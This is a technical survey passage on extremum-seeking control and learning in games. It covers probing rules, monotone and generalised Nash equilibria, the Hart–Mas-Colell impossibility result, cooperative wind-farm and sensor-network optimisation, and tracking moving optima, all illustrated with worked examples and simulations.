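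The action never moves faster than √(α_i ω_i), whatever the value of the cost. The rule works because changes in the cost speed up or slow down the phase of the cosine. While the action moves towards higher cost, the phase advances faster than ω_i, so this part of the cycle ends sooner. While it moves towards lower cost, the phase advances more slowly, so the action spends more of each cycle moving in this direction.

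The bracket gives the speed of the drift. Expanding the cosine gives b₁ = √α_i cos(k_i J_i) and b₂ = −√α_i sin(k_i J_i). In the bracket the squares of the cosine and the sine add up to one, which leaves

dz_i/dt = −(α_i k_i/2) ∂J_i/∂x_i.

Adding a constant to the cost only shifts the phase, so a firm with large fixed costs needs no high-pass filter.

The theorem covers quadratic games with diagonal dominance and players who start near the equilibrium. The error shrinks exponentially to a remainder written O(1/ω), which in the paper means only that the remainder tends to zero as the frequency grows. The remainder shrinks more slowly than 1/ω because the action's own oscillation has amplitude √(α_i/ω_i), so a player must quadruple its frequency to halve this oscillation.

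The simulated market has four firms with equilibrium prices of about 42.88, 40.93, 37.84 and 35.09. Firm 1 starts at 52, firm 3 at 33.50, and the other two at their equilibrium prices. All four settle near equilibrium. However, the approximating system would have firm 1 initially cut its price at a rate of about 9.2, while the firm's actual price can change at a rate of at most √(0.05 × 30) ≈ 1.2. The frequency is therefore too low for the approximation to be accurate that far from equilibrium. The firm approaches its equilibrium price more slowly than the averaged equation predicts, and because the theorem is local, it does not guarantee that the firm will get there at all.

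### When gradient play goes round in circles

Take the costs J₁ = x₁x₂ and J₂ = −x₁x₂. Player 1 wants the product to be small and player 2 wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither can change the product alone. Gradient play gives

dx₁/dt = −kx₂ and dx₂/dt = kx₁.

The derivative of x₁² + x₂² is −2kx₁x₂ + 2kx₁x₂ = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium for ever at their initial distance. If they instead act in rounds with step size η, each round multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), and they spiral outwards.

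The pseudogradient G(x) = (x₂, −x₁) satisfies (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) = 0 for all x and y. The game is therefore monotone, which means that this product is never negative. It is not strongly monotone, because that would require a positive product whenever x and y differ. The players' interests were opposed in the same way in the earlier example with the extra terms ½x₁² and ½x₂², but the curvature from each player's own term turned the circular path into a spiral.

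Probing cannot stop this circling. Averaging theorems use the convergence of the averaged system to show that the real one converges, and here the averaged system doesn't converge. It also doesn't correct small errors, which can slowly widen or narrow the circle.

In 2021 Krilašević and Grammatico proposed a rule in which each player keeps a second number, z_i. Leaving out the probing, and measuring time so that the gains are one, it reads

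dz_i/dt = −z_i + u_i,

du_i/dt = −u_i + z_i − ∂J_i/∂x_i.

The number z_i is a running average of the player's own past guesses. The new term z_i − u_i pulls the current guess u_i back towards that average. When the players' guesses move in a circle, their recent average lies inside it, so the term pulls them inwards.

A short argument shows that this works in every monotone game with an equilibrium x*. Let V be half the sum of the squared distances of u and z from x*. Differentiating V gives

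dV/dt = −|u − z|² − (u − x*)·G(u).

Because G(x*) = 0, monotonicity makes the last product non-negative, so V falls whenever u and z differ. If u and z stay equal, z stops moving, and so does u. This is possible only where G(u) = 0, so the players can come to rest only at an equilibrium.

For the costs x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂, the equations have an exact solution. The error turns at half its former speed and eventually shrinks as e^(−0.134t), so each full turn reduces it to about 19 per cent of its previous size. The rate depends strongly on the scale of the costs. Doubling both costs makes the error shrink roughly as e^(−t). Dividing both by ten lowers the rate to 0.00125, about a hundredth of the original, because the players barely move away from their running averages and the pull therefore has little effect.

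The full rule estimates the slope by probing and smooths the estimate with a filter. The proof of semi-global practical stability assumes that an equilibrium exists, the game is monotone and the actions are unconstrained. It also assumes that each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own action and grows without limit.

Their first simulation uses a game with costs x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂, shifted so that the equilibrium is at (2, −3). The players' actions converge under the new rule, but they circle the equilibrium under the rule of Frihauf and co-authors, with or without a smoothing filter. In principle, smoothing makes the circling worse, because it delays the slope estimate, and a delayed response to a circling rival pushes a player outwards. The example does not satisfy the paper's assumption of strict convexity, since each cost is linear in the player's own action. But the proof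 needs that assumption mainly to ensure that an equilibrium exists, and this game has one.

The second simulation has three power producers and a market regulator. Producer i supplies u_i and has the cost u_i(u_i − 2U_i) − λu_i, where λ is the price. The regulator sets λ and has the cost λ(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 350), so it raises the price whenever supply is below the demand of 350. With U = (172, 47, 66), the players converge to the equilibrium, where the price is 43.33 and the producers supply about 193.7, 68.7 and 87.7. The regulator does not need to probe, because it can observe the gap between supply and demand directly.

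### Limits on what players may do

The regulator's price lets each producer respond on its own to the joint requirement that supply equal demand. The learning rules for games in which players share a resource are based on the same idea.

Suppose two users of a network have the costs (x₁ − 3)² and (x₂ − 2)², and the network can carry at most 4 units, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, neither user can lower its cost by a change that the limit allows while the other's usage stays fixed. This game has infinitely many such equilibria. They are all the ways to split the 4 units between (2, 2), where user 1 gets less than it wants, and (3, 1), where user 2 does.

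The learning rules are designed to find the variational equilibrium, in which all players face the same price for the shared resource. Here each user minimises its own cost plus λx_i, which gives x₁ = 3 − λ/2 and x₂ = 2 − λ/2. These add up to 4 when λ = 1, so the equilibrium is (2.5, 1.5), and each user takes half a unit less than it would at a price of zero.

Adding the price creates a mathematical difficulty because the new game is not strongly monotone, even if the original game is. The users want the term λ(x₁ + x₂ − 4) to be small, while whoever sets the price acts as if trying to make it large. This is the same conflict as in the earlier example with x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂.

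Krilašević and Grammatico (2020), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria in multi-agent dynamical systems via extremum seeking control*, dealt with this for strongly monotone games. Write the shared limits as Ax ≤ b. In the version for players who know their slopes, each one follows

du_i/dt = −u_i + proj(u_i − γ_i(∂J_i/∂x_i + A_iᵀλ)),

where proj picks the nearest point that the player's private limits allow. The player always moves towards a permitted point, so it never leaves its permitted range. A central coordinator sets the prices by

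dλ/dt = −λ + max(0, λ + γ₀(Au − b + 2A du/dt)).

The coordinator responds to the current excess Au − b and to how fast the players are changing it. Responding to the rate of change helps prevent circling.

When players can only measure their costs, they estimate the slope by a kind of running regression instead of demodulation. A player's cost changes partly because the others move and partly because it moves itself:

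dJ_i/dt = θ₀ + θ₁ du_i/dt.

The player estimates both numbers by comparing changes in cost with its own speed, and θ₁ is the slope it needs. Krilašević and Grammatico also extended the method to agents with their own dynamics and applied it to wind farms and robot networks.

*A distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm based on extremum seeking control* (Xiao, Cai and Wei, 2022) removes the coordinator when the players' actions must add up to a fixed total, Σd_i. Each player knows its own d_i and keeps its own copy, μ_i, of the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. It raises the copy when its action exceeds d_i, and also moves it towards its neighbours' copies. A correction term, which sums to zero over all players, lets the copies reach the same value even if individual players stay above or below their d_i. The average of the copies therefore responds to the total excess,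 although no player calculates that total.

Xiao and co-authors replace private limits with penalties. If a player must keep g(x_i) ≤ 0, it measures g and adds p_i·max(0, g(x_i)) to its cost. The penalty begins only when the player crosses the limit, so the player can break the limit while learning. The factor p_i must exceed a threshold that the player doesn't know, so in practice the player picks a large value.

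The probes in this scheme fade away to avoid a lasting oscillation. However, the learning speed is proportional to the squared amplitude, so probes that fade too quickly can stop the learning before the players get close to the equilibrium. If the amplitude decays as e^(−rt), the players learn in total only as much as they would in a time 1/(2r) with a constant probe at the initial amplitude. The proof therefore assumes that the amplitude changes much more slowly than everything else.

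Neither scheme covers games that are merely monotone, and the 2021 rule with running averages does not extend to limited actions in the obvious way. When a projection cuts a player's move short, the quantity V can rise. Krilašević and Grammatico (2023), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, found a way round this for shared limits g_j(x) ≤ 0. They kept the prices positive without a projection, by multiplying each price's rate of change by the price itself:

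dλ_j/dt = λ_j(g_j(u) − λ_j + w_j),

dw_j/dt = −w_j + λ_j.

A price changes more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For the same reason, a price that starts at exactly zero stays there, and the players ignore the corresponding limit. Every price must therefore start above zero. The players obey the shared limits only in the long run and may break them before then.

The three schemes compare as follows.

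| Scheme | Games | Private limits | What the players communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (2020) | Strongly monotone | The rule enforces them | Each sends its action and rate of change to a coordinator, who broadcasts the prices |
| Local copies of the price (2022) | Strongly monotone | Penalties on measured violations | Each sends its copy of the price to its neighbours |
| No projection (2023) | Monotone | Only approximately, through penalties | A coordinator works out the prices from the shared limits |

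None of these schemes is strictly payoff-based, because a user cannot tell from its own cost whether the network is full and must get that information elsewhere. Players who can all measure the shared quantity, such as the voltage of a power line, might not need to exchange messages, but they would still have to agree on a price.

### Rules that switch, and a game of rock-paper-scissors

Many useful learning rules are not smooth, because a player may restart its search, switch between two methods or jump to whichever option currently looks best. Engineers call a system hybrid if it combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Momentum-Based Nash Set Seeking over Networks via Multi-Time Scale Hybrid Dynamic Inclusions* (2021) used jumps to reset the momentum of players, including players who measure only their own costs.

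*Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (Poveda and Teel, 2025) gives a general result for such rules. If a rule would bring the players to a target set when they know their slopes exactly, and it meets some mild regularity conditions, then replacing the slopes with filtered estimates from probing gives a rule that is semi-globally practically stable. The target may be a set of points instead of a single equilibrium. The designer must choose the rule's own parameters first, then the speed of the filter, then the amplitude of the probing and finally its frequency.

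They illustrate the result with rock-paper-scissors. Three agents have actions u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are never negative and always add up to one. The agents want to maximise the payoffs

u₁(u₂ − u₃), u₂(u₃ − u₁) and u₃(u₁ − u₂).

(The article prints the second payoff with the opposite sign, but then the game would fail the stability condition that the argument relies on.) The equilibrium is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the players followed the slopes u₂ − u₃, u₃ − u₁ and u₁ − u₂, their actions would circle it.

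The agents instead use a best-response rule. At each moment the whole group moves at rate k towards the triangle corner for the action with the highest estimated slope. The highest of the three slopes, m, is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. With exact slopes, m obeys dm/dt = −km under this rule, so the group converges exponentially in a game where gradient play would never settle.

In the simulations, paths from three starting points come close to the equilibrium. With k = 0.005, m takes 200 units of time to fall to 37 per cent of its initial value, and the probes complete millions of oscillations in that time. The slow wobble that remains comes from the switching between corners, not from the probes.

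Under this rule, someone has to compare all three estimates to find the highest slope, and all three agents have to move together to keep the total at one. The rule therefore suits a central controller, or a large population choosing between three options, better than three rivals who keep their payoffs private.

### Players who can move only in certain directions

Another way to keep players within a joint limit is to give them only moves that satisfy it. In *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026), the players share one state, such as the position of an object on a curved surface. Each player can push the state only in certain directions, which change from place to place. To maximise its payoff, each player pushes in each of its directions in proportion to how fast its payoff rises in that direction.

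In one example, two players move a point on the upper half of a sphere. Player 1 can change only x₁ and the height x₃, and player 2 can change only x₂ and x₃. Apart from a constant, player 1's payoff is x₃ + x₂ and player 2's is x₃ + x₁. The only equilibrium is the top of the sphere. Player 1 would gain there if x₂ rose, but only player 2 can change x₂.

The point ends up in a different place depending on which player tilts it first. The Lie bracket of the two motions is a rotation about the vertical axis, which neither player can produce alone. Systems whose available motions combine in this way, such as the parked car, are called non-holonomic.

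Since the players no longer have separate actions, the definition of an equilibrium has to change. Abdelgalil and co-authors use the word "leaf" for the curve or surface that a player can reach by its own pushes alone. At a leafwise Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by a small move along its own leaf. With two players, this is an ordinary local Nash equilibrium in suitably chosen coordinates, but such coordinates may not exist when there are three or more players.

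The theory assumes that the players' directions are independent and together cover every direction in which the state can move. On the sphere, this assumption fails at the equator, where both players can only push the state up or down. Where the assumption holds, the gains do not affect the positions of the equilibria, so no player can move an equilibrium by learning faster.

At an equilibrium, a player's payoff is flat in its own directions but may still slope in the other players' directions. When the state moves, the player's own directions turn, and part of that slope can then lie along them. The usual matrix of second derivatives leaves out this effect, so a new stability test adds a term for it. If every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has a negative real part, the equilibrium attracts nearby states exponentially. The test does not cover states far away. At the top of the sphere,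 both eigenvalues are −1.

In a second example, two players divide a fixed resource into three shares. Player 1 can move resource between shares 1 and 3, and player 2 between shares 2 and 3. The shares always add to one, so the players need no coordinator or price. The speed of every transfer is proportional to the product of the shares, x₁x₂x₃, which keeps the shares positive but slows learning. With one choice of payoffs, the equilibrium is (2/9, 2/9, 5/9), and the slowest part of the error decays at a rate of only 0.00075.

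Players who know only their payoffs can approximate these dynamics with fast oscillations, for example by putting the payoff inside a cosine, as the rule with bounded speed does.

### Why no simple rule solves every game

Each of these guarantees covers a class of games. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that a broad family of rules can't do without such a restriction. They considered rules of the form

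dx_i/dt = F_i(x; J_i).

Hart and Mas-Colell call dynamics uncoupled if player i's motion may depend on everyone's current actions and on its own cost function, but not on the others' cost functions. In their setting, each player chooses among finitely many actions, and x_i contains the probabilities with which player i chooses them. They prove that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

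It makes several assumptions about the rule:

- The function F_i is smooth and does not change with time.
- The players' current actions are the whole state, so the players have no other memory.
- The equilibrium is a resting point, and the eigenvalues of the linearised motion there have non-zero real parts.

The core of the argument also works for continuous actions. Take the circling game with a movable equilibrium:

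J₁ = x₁(x₂ − b₁) and J₂ = −x₂(x₁ − b₂).

Player 1 has an incentive to move unless x₂ = b₁, and player 2 has one unless x₁ = b₂, so the equilibrium is (b₂, b₁). If b₁ is fixed and b₂ varies, the equilibrium moves along the line x₂ = b₁. Player 1 must stay still at each of these equilibria, but its rule cannot depend on b₂, which appears only in player 2's cost. F₁ must therefore be zero along the whole line, so its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero there. By the same reasoning, the derivative of F₂ with respect to x₂ is zero at the equilibrium. The matrix of derivatives then has zeros on its diagonal, so its two eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot both have negative real parts, so the equilibrium cannot attract the players exponentially.

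With two players the eigenvalues may be purely imaginary, as in the circling game, and the linearised motion then doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Hart and Mas-Colell used three players, each with two actions, arranged in a ring so that each player's best action depends on what one neighbour does. The eigenvalues are then the three cube roots of one number. Unless that number is zero, at least one root has a positive real part, and the players move away from the equilibrium.

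Players who probe have much less information than this theorem allows, since they know neither their own cost function nor the others' actions. Gradient play is an uncoupled rule, so the theorem applies to it and to the average motion of the probing rules that approximate it. The probing rules fall outside the formal class because they depend on time and never come to rest. But at high frequency they closely follow their average motion, so if that motion leads away from an equilibrium, probing does too.

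The rule with running averages is uncoupled, but it falls outside the class because z_i gives each player a memory. It converges in the circling game for every b₁ and b₂. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium – Except When They Do* (2023), Sarah Toonsi and Jeff Shamma studied how much memory can achieve. They added extra states to gradient play in finite games and looked at isolated equilibria in which every player chooses each action with positive probability.

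They proved that for any one such game, some rule with extra states, which serve as memory, converges to the equilibrium from nearby and still works if the payoffs change slightly. But no single rule of this kind works for every such game, even among those with only one equilibrium of this type. A player who knows only its own payoff cannot tell which rule its game needs.

The rule with running averages also fails to stabilise some games. In the game with J₁ = ½x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and J₂ = ½x₂² + 2x₁x₂, gradient play drives the players apart. The pull towards past guesses slows them down, but the part of their error with opposite signs still grows, as e^(0.618t) instead of e^t. Toonsi and Shamma found a related obstacle in coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices. To hold the players at a mixed equilibrium of such a game, the rule's extra states may have to be unstable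 on their own, so that they would grow without limit if the payoffs stopped responding. Such a rule would be hard to justify as a model of learning and risky to build into a machine.

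## Teams and networks of agents that optimise together, 2012 to 2026

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is about players who respond only to their own payoffs. The owner of a wind farm can avoid this restriction by choosing what each turbine measures. If every turbine measures the whole farm's output, they all adjust to increase the same quantity, so they cannot circle an equilibrium as rivals can.

The choice matters because a turbine that takes as much energy as it can from the wind leaves slower air for the turbines behind it. The farm may produce more if the front turbines take a little less.

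### What an agent measures decides what it optimises

Suppose two agents have the costs

J₁ = x₁² − 2x₁ + ½x₁x₂ and J₂ = x₂² − 2x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

If each agent probes and measures its own cost, agent 1 finds the slope 2x₁ − 2 + ½x₂, and agent 2 finds the same expression with the indices swapped. Both x₁ and x₂ settle at 0.8, the Nash equilibrium, where the two costs add up to −1.28.

If both agents measure the sum W = J₁ + J₂ and nothing else changes, agent 1 finds the slope of W with respect to x₁, which is 2x₁ − 2 + x₂. Both agents settle at 2/3, and the total falls to −1.33. An agent that measures only its own cost never detects that its action also affects the other's cost through the term ½x₁x₂.

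The improvement depends on both agents measuring the total cost. If agent 1 measures the total and agent 2 measures only its own cost, they settle at 0.57 and 0.86. Agent 1's cost is then −0.57, worse than the −0.64 it had at the Nash equilibrium, while agent 2's cost improves to −0.73. This imbalance does not matter if the machines have a single owner, but separate firms would need a contract.

### Broadcasting the total

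The simplest way to align the agents is to add up all their costs in one place and send every agent the total. This makes it harder to choose frequencies. Agents that do not affect one another's costs can normally share a frequency, but when they all measure the total, every probe shows up in every agent's measurement, so each agent needs its own frequency.

The total is also noisier. If N cost measurements have independent errors with variance σ², their sum has variance Nσ², while the slope that each agent estimates may be no larger than before. The mean-square error that a constant gain leaves, ησ²/(a²J″), is then N times as large. A farm of 100 turbines would have to learn about 100 times as slowly to be as accurate as a single turbine.

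### Designing each agent's cost

A designer can avoid both problems by giving each agent only the terms of the total that contain its own action. In the example, agent i would get the cost x_i² − 2x_i + x₁x₂, with the whole interaction instead of half of it. This cost has the same slope in x_i as W, so W is a potential for the new game, and agents that probe these costs settle at 2/3. In a large team, each agent then measures only what happens near it. But the designer must know which agents affect which terms, and in a wind farm this changes with the wind direction.

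Krilašević and Grammatico simulated four wheeled robots whose costs have a potential. Each robot looks for the source of its own signal, but should stay near the others in case one of them breaks down. Its cost is its squared distance from the source plus 0.04 times the sum of its squared distances from the other three.

The distance between each pair of robots counts once in this game's potential but twice in the sum of the four costs, because it appears in both robots' costs. The robots therefore stay further apart than they would if they minimised the sum. To minimise the original sum, a designer would have to raise the weight on these distances in each robot's cost to 0.08.

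A central coordinator also limits the horizontal and vertical distance between any two robots to 14 units. The sources for robots 2 and 4 are 28 units apart horizontally, at −12 and 16, so the limit keeps both robots from their sources, and at the equilibrium they stand at about −5.2 and 8.8. In the simulations, smaller and slower probes brought the robots closer to the equilibrium but took longer. Krilašević and Grammatico give in hours the time the robots took to get within 1.5 units of the equilibrium.

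### Estimating the total from neighbours' messages

Agents can also work out the total among themselves. Menon and Baras (2014), in *Collaborative Extremum Seeking for Welfare Optimization*, combined probing with a consensus algorithm, a rule by which agents in a network come to agree on an average by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In the simplest version, and in the notation used here, agent i follows

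dy_i/dt = J_i(x) − y_i − Σ_j (q_i − q_j),

dq_i/dt = Σ_j (y_i − y_j),

du_i/dt = −(2k/a_i) y_i sin ω_i t,

where the sums run over the agent's neighbours. The number y_i is agent i's estimate of the average cost, and q_i is a correction that removes disagreement.

If the costs are constant, the corrections stop changing only when all the estimates in a connected network are equal. When the first equation is summed over all agents, every difference q_i − q_j appears once with each sign and cancels, so at rest the estimates have the same sum as the costs. Each y_i therefore settles at W/N. Multiplying it by the agent's own sine gives 1/N times the slope of W, so the group descends the total cost, but at 1/N of the usual speed unless the designer raises the gain.

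Each agent sends two numbers, y_i and q_i, to its neighbours and never reveals its action or its cost function. The links must be two-way and connect the whole network, and the frequencies must satisfy the three conditions for quadratic games. If the agents start close enough to a strict local minimum of W, their actions converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of it. This neighbourhood shrinks as the gain, the amplitude and the frequency decrease. The frequency matters because the estimates must track the probes.

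Dougherty and Guay (2017), in *An Extremum-Seeking Controller for Distributed Optimization Over Sensor Networks*, likewise used consensus to give every agent an estimate of the total cost. Their scheme also handles constraints.

The two agents in the example show what happens when the messages are too slow for the probes. If both probe at nearly the same frequency and learn slowly, the equations above lead to these results:

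| Probing frequency | Action of each agent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | −1.333 |
| 1 | 0.706 | −1.329 |
| 2 | 0.923 | −1.136 |
| 10 | 0.807 | −1.275 |

At a frequency of 10, the network smooths out almost all of the ripple that an agent causes in the other's cost. Each agent therefore responds to little more than its own cost, and the pair ends up close to the Nash equilibrium. At a frequency of 2, the result is worse than with no messages, because the other agent's cost arrives nearly half a cycle late. Its slope then enters with the wrong sign, so each agent treats an increase in the other's cost as a decrease.

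Menon and Baras tested their scheme on a simulated row of three wind turbines, 77 metres in diameter and five diameters apart, in a wind of 10 metres per second. Each turbine adjusts its axial induction factor, which measures how much the rotor slows the wind. A turbine on its own produces the most power at a factor of 1/3. All three started at 1/3 and came close to the settings that maximise the row's total output in the model. The last turbine stayed near 1/3 because it has no turbine behind it.

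They then varied the speed of the consensus algorithm by a factor of a million. The turbines learned successfully if consensus ran at least ten times as fast as learning. When consensus was very slow, the turbines returned to about 1/3 each, the Nash equilibrium.

The simulation leaves out the delay of about 77 seconds before a change in the air reaches the end of the row at this wind speed. On a real farm, the probing oscillations would need to be slow compared with this delay. At ten minutes per oscillation, the simulated run of about 95 oscillations would take about 16 hours.

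### Agreeing on a single decision

In some teams, all the agents must agree on one decision, such as the temperature of a shared office. In *Extremum Seeking Tracking for Derivative-free Distributed Optimization* (Mimmo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2021), each agent keeps its own copy of the decision and estimates the slope of its own cost by probing at that copy. It adds to this slope a correction z_i, which it learns from its neighbours' slopes. The agent then moves its copy against the corrected slope and towards its neighbours' copies.

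Suppose one person's discomfort is (x − 19)² and another's is (x − 22)². Their total discomfort is lowest at 20.5 degrees, where the slopes are 3 and −3. Without corrections, these slopes would pull the two copies apart. The corrections settle at −3 and 3, cancelling the slopes so that both copies can rest at 20.5. Because the corrections start at zero and always add up to zero, the copies can rest only where the slopes also add up to zero.

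Each agent's cost here depends only on its own copy of the decision, so the agents' probes do not interfere and all agents can use the same frequencies. If the decision consists of n numbers, an agent needs different frequencies only for its own n probes, and it sends 2n numbers to its neighbours in each round.

The theorem gives semi-global practical convergence at an exponential rate. It holds when each agent's cost is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive value, and when the cost's slope does not change too abruptly.

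Mimmo and colleagues simulated networks of 5 to 30 agents and one of 250, with decisions made up of 10 or 20 numbers. With 10 agents and 10 numbers, the scheme did better than an algorithm that estimates slopes from two measurements per round. The step size must be smaller when there are more agents, which slows learning. Decisions with more numbers also require more frequencies, so measuring a slope takes longer.

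### Agents that cooperate inside a team and compete outside it

In an N-cluster game, the players in each cluster minimise the sum of their costs, while the clusters seek a Nash equilibrium with one another. For example, the clusters may be two rival firms and the players their plants. Pang and Hu (2023) studied such games in *Gradient-free nash equilibrium seeking in N-cluster games with uncoordinated constant step-sizes*. Ye, Hu and Xu (2021) applied extremum seeking to them in *An extremum seeking-based approach for Nash equilibrium seeking in N-cluster noncooperative games*. In principle, each agent needs only the total cost of its own cluster, so rivals need not exchange messages.

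Joining a cluster is not always attractive. Let three agents have the costs

J_i = x_i² − 2x_i + ½x_i(sum of the other two actions).

| Arrangement | Actions of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Cost of agents 1 and 2, each | Cost of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.667, 0.667, 0.667 | −0.444 | −0.444 |
| Agents 1 and 2 cooperate | 0.545, 0.545, 0.727 | −0.446 | −0.529 |
| All three cooperate | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

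When agents 1 and 2 hold back, agent 3 expands and takes nearly all the benefit. Agent 3 does better outside the team than in a team of three, so it would join only if compensated.

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking of N-Coalition Noncooperative Games* extends the extremum seeking approach to players that cannot change their speed instantly and face unknown disturbances, and applies it to drone swarms.

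### Electricity bills, mobile sensors and oil wells

In *Decentralized Optimal Load Scheduling using Extremum Seeking-Based Optimization*, Ye, Hu and Spanos (2014) included compensation in their design for managing electricity use, and simulated five large industrial users with heating and air conditioning. The price per unit rises with the total load, so each user makes electricity more expensive for the others. The users do not know the pricing formula. Each keeps estimates of all five loads, compares them with its neighbours' estimates, and probes to learn how load affects price.

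At the Nash equilibrium the total load is 729.1, and the users' combined cost, including discomfort, is 42,608 cents. In the simulation, the users' estimates approached a solution with a total load of 627.8 and a cost of 28,994 cents, which is 32 per cent less. (The published equilibrium costs appear to use a discomfort weight of 0.5 instead of the stated 0.8. With 0.8 the equilibrium would cost about 44,300 cents, and the saving would be about 35 per cent.)

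The largest user's cost roughly halves, but the smallest user's falls by less than a tenth. Ye and colleagues therefore propose that, before they start, the users sign a contract to share the gain. One version of the contract reduces every user's equilibrium cost by the same percentage. Another uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that rewards each member for what it adds to the group.

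The scheme would be demanding for the electricity company, which would have to tell each user the price at that user's own estimate of the total load. A meter shows only the price at the actual load, and the five estimates differ until the users agree. Ye and Hu (2016), in *Distributed Extremum Seeking for Constrained Networked Optimization*, later applied a distributed scheme to energy consumption in smart grids, which are power networks whose users and suppliers exchange data.

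*Distributed seeking of nash equilibria with applications to mobile sensor networks* presents simulations of vehicles performing four tasks: staying in contact, taking up a formation, meeting at one point and spreading out to cover an area. The designer changes only the cost that each vehicle measures to switch between tasks. The learning rule works for vehicles controlled through their speed or through a force, and for wheeled vehicles that cannot move sideways.

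In *Extremum Seeking and Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Distributed Feedback Optimization*, Liu, Krstić and Jiang study agents whose dynamics are linear but not precisely known. Coordinators use extremum seeking to adjust each agent's target, and a separate controller brings the agent's output to that target.

*Dither signals optimization in constrained multi-agent extremum seeking control* (2021) demonstrates that many small probes can add up to a large disturbance in a shared system. If 100 oil wells feed one pipeline and each adds a sine wave of amplitude 1 at its own frequency, the combined flow typically varies by about 7 and can occasionally vary by nearly 100. Wells that do not affect one another's measured costs could share a frequency and space their phases evenly, so that their probes cancel in the pipeline. Krilašević's thesis, *Derivative-free Equilibrium Seeking in Multi-Agent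 Systems* (2023), simulates the choice of probing signals in oil extraction as a game, as well as a controller that reduces distortion in the current from solar panels.

The results given here for robots, turbines and electricity users all come from simulations. *Extremum Seeking Control* describes significant industrial use of the method in general, which is weak evidence that teams of probing agents work as well outside simulations as in them.

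### Following an optimum that moves

The best settings for a wind farm change whenever the wind changes direction. Krilašević and Grammatico simulated this with a farm whose coordinator broadcasts the total output to every turbine. Adjacent rows had to keep their induction factors within 0.03 of each other so that their mechanical stress would be similar. The wind blew at 8 metres per second and changed direction twice, and the turbines got close to the best settings. But each direction lasted 50,000 units of time. If the unit is a second, as the turbines' time constant of 10 suggests, that is nearly 14 hours, and real wind seldom stays steady that long.

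An agent needs no extra rule to follow a moving optimum, because it keeps measuring the slope. But it follows at a distance. Suppose the optimum x* moves at a constant speed v. The averaged error e = u − x* then obeys

de/dt = −kJ″e − v,

and settles at −v/(kJ″). The slope at this distance is just steep enough to make the guess move as fast as the optimum. Doubling the speed of the drift doubles the lag, and doubling the gain halves it.

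In a game, the players' lags can reinforce each other. Suppose rising material costs push up both firms' marginal costs in the duopoly at speed v. Both equilibrium prices then rise at speed v, and both firms' prices lag behind them by v/(5k). This is twice the lag of v/(10k) that a firm would have if its best price rose at the same speed but its rival's price were fixed. The lag is larger when both firms are learning because each firm's lagging price keeps the other's best price low.

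Noise limits how far a higher gain can help. For an agent that acts in rounds with gain η, and an optimum that moves by v per round, the mean-square error is about

v²/(η²J″²) + ησ²/(a²J″).

The first term is the squared lag, and the second is the error that noise sustains. The sum is smallest when

η³ = 2v²a²/(σ²J″).

For example, a firm might set its price once a day against a fixed rival, with J″ = 10, a = 0.5 and profit figures that are typically off by 20. If its best price rises by 0.01 a day, a gain of 0.001 leaves a typical error of 1.08, nearly all of it due to lag. The best gain, 0.0023, reduces the typical error to 0.75. To reduce it further, the firm would have to probe more widely or measure its profit more accurately.

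At the best gain, the typical error grows as the cube root of the drift speed, so the error doubles when the optimum moves eight times as fast. The error also grows as the cube root of the noise variance, so it is about 4.6 times as large for a team of 100 agents that all measure a noisy total as for a single agent with the same probe and curvature.

Gains that shrink to zero are unsuitable when the optimum moves. With a gain proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds, the lag behind a steady drift eventually grows in proportion to k. Probes that shrink to zero can cause the same problem. Stanković and Johansson keep their gain and probe amplitude above a positive minimum, which lets the players keep following changes.

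An agent can remove the lag behind a steady drift by also learning the drift's speed. Let g be the measured slope, and add a second number w:

du/dt = w − kg and dw/dt = −k₂g.

As long as the guess lags behind the optimum, the slope is not zero and w keeps changing. It settles when it equals the drift speed and the slope is zero, so the guess moves along with the optimum. Noise also disturbs w, and if the drift suddenly stops, the guess overshoots until w has adjusted.

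## Slow systems, delays and faster convergence, 2013 to 2026

A player lags behind a moving optimum even when its cost responds at once, and it lags further if its actions take time to have an effect. In most of the games described so far, the cost a player measured depended on what all the players were doing at that moment. If customers instead react to a new price over several weeks, today's profit reflects earlier prices, which both firms may have changed since.

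### Games played through a dynamic system

Let z again be the state of the plant. All the players' actions x now drive it through dz/dt = f(z, x), and player i measures the cost h_i(z). If the players held x constant, the state would settle at l(x). The settled costs h_i(l(x)) define the game the players want to solve, but the plant never settles completely because the players keep probing.

Frihauf, Krstic and Başar (2013), in *Nash equilibrium seeking for dynamic systems with non-quadratic payoffs*, proved that players who start near a stable equilibrium and use the sinusoidal rule still reach its neighbourhood when the plant and payoffs are general nonlinear functions. The bias again depends on the probing amplitudes and the higher derivatives of the payoffs. Zahedi, Khayatian and colleagues (2020), in *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Differential Games*, restate the assumptions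 that, for every set of constant actions, the plant has exactly one resting state and returns to it exponentially after a small disturbance.

As for a single agent, the plant must settle fast compared with every probe, and the probes must be fast compared with the learning. A simple plant shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose player i's action reaches the costs only through a lag,

dz_i/dt = −z_i + x_i.

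The lag shrinks the player's probe and delays it, so the measured slope is the true slope divided by 1 + ω_i². The player measures 99 per cent of the slope at a probe frequency of 0.1, half at 1, and only 1 per cent at 10. The sign stays correct, so a single lag only slows the player down. With two such lags in series, the true slope is multiplied by (1 − ω_i²)/(1 + ω_i²)², which is negative at frequencies above 1 and makes the player move away from its best action.

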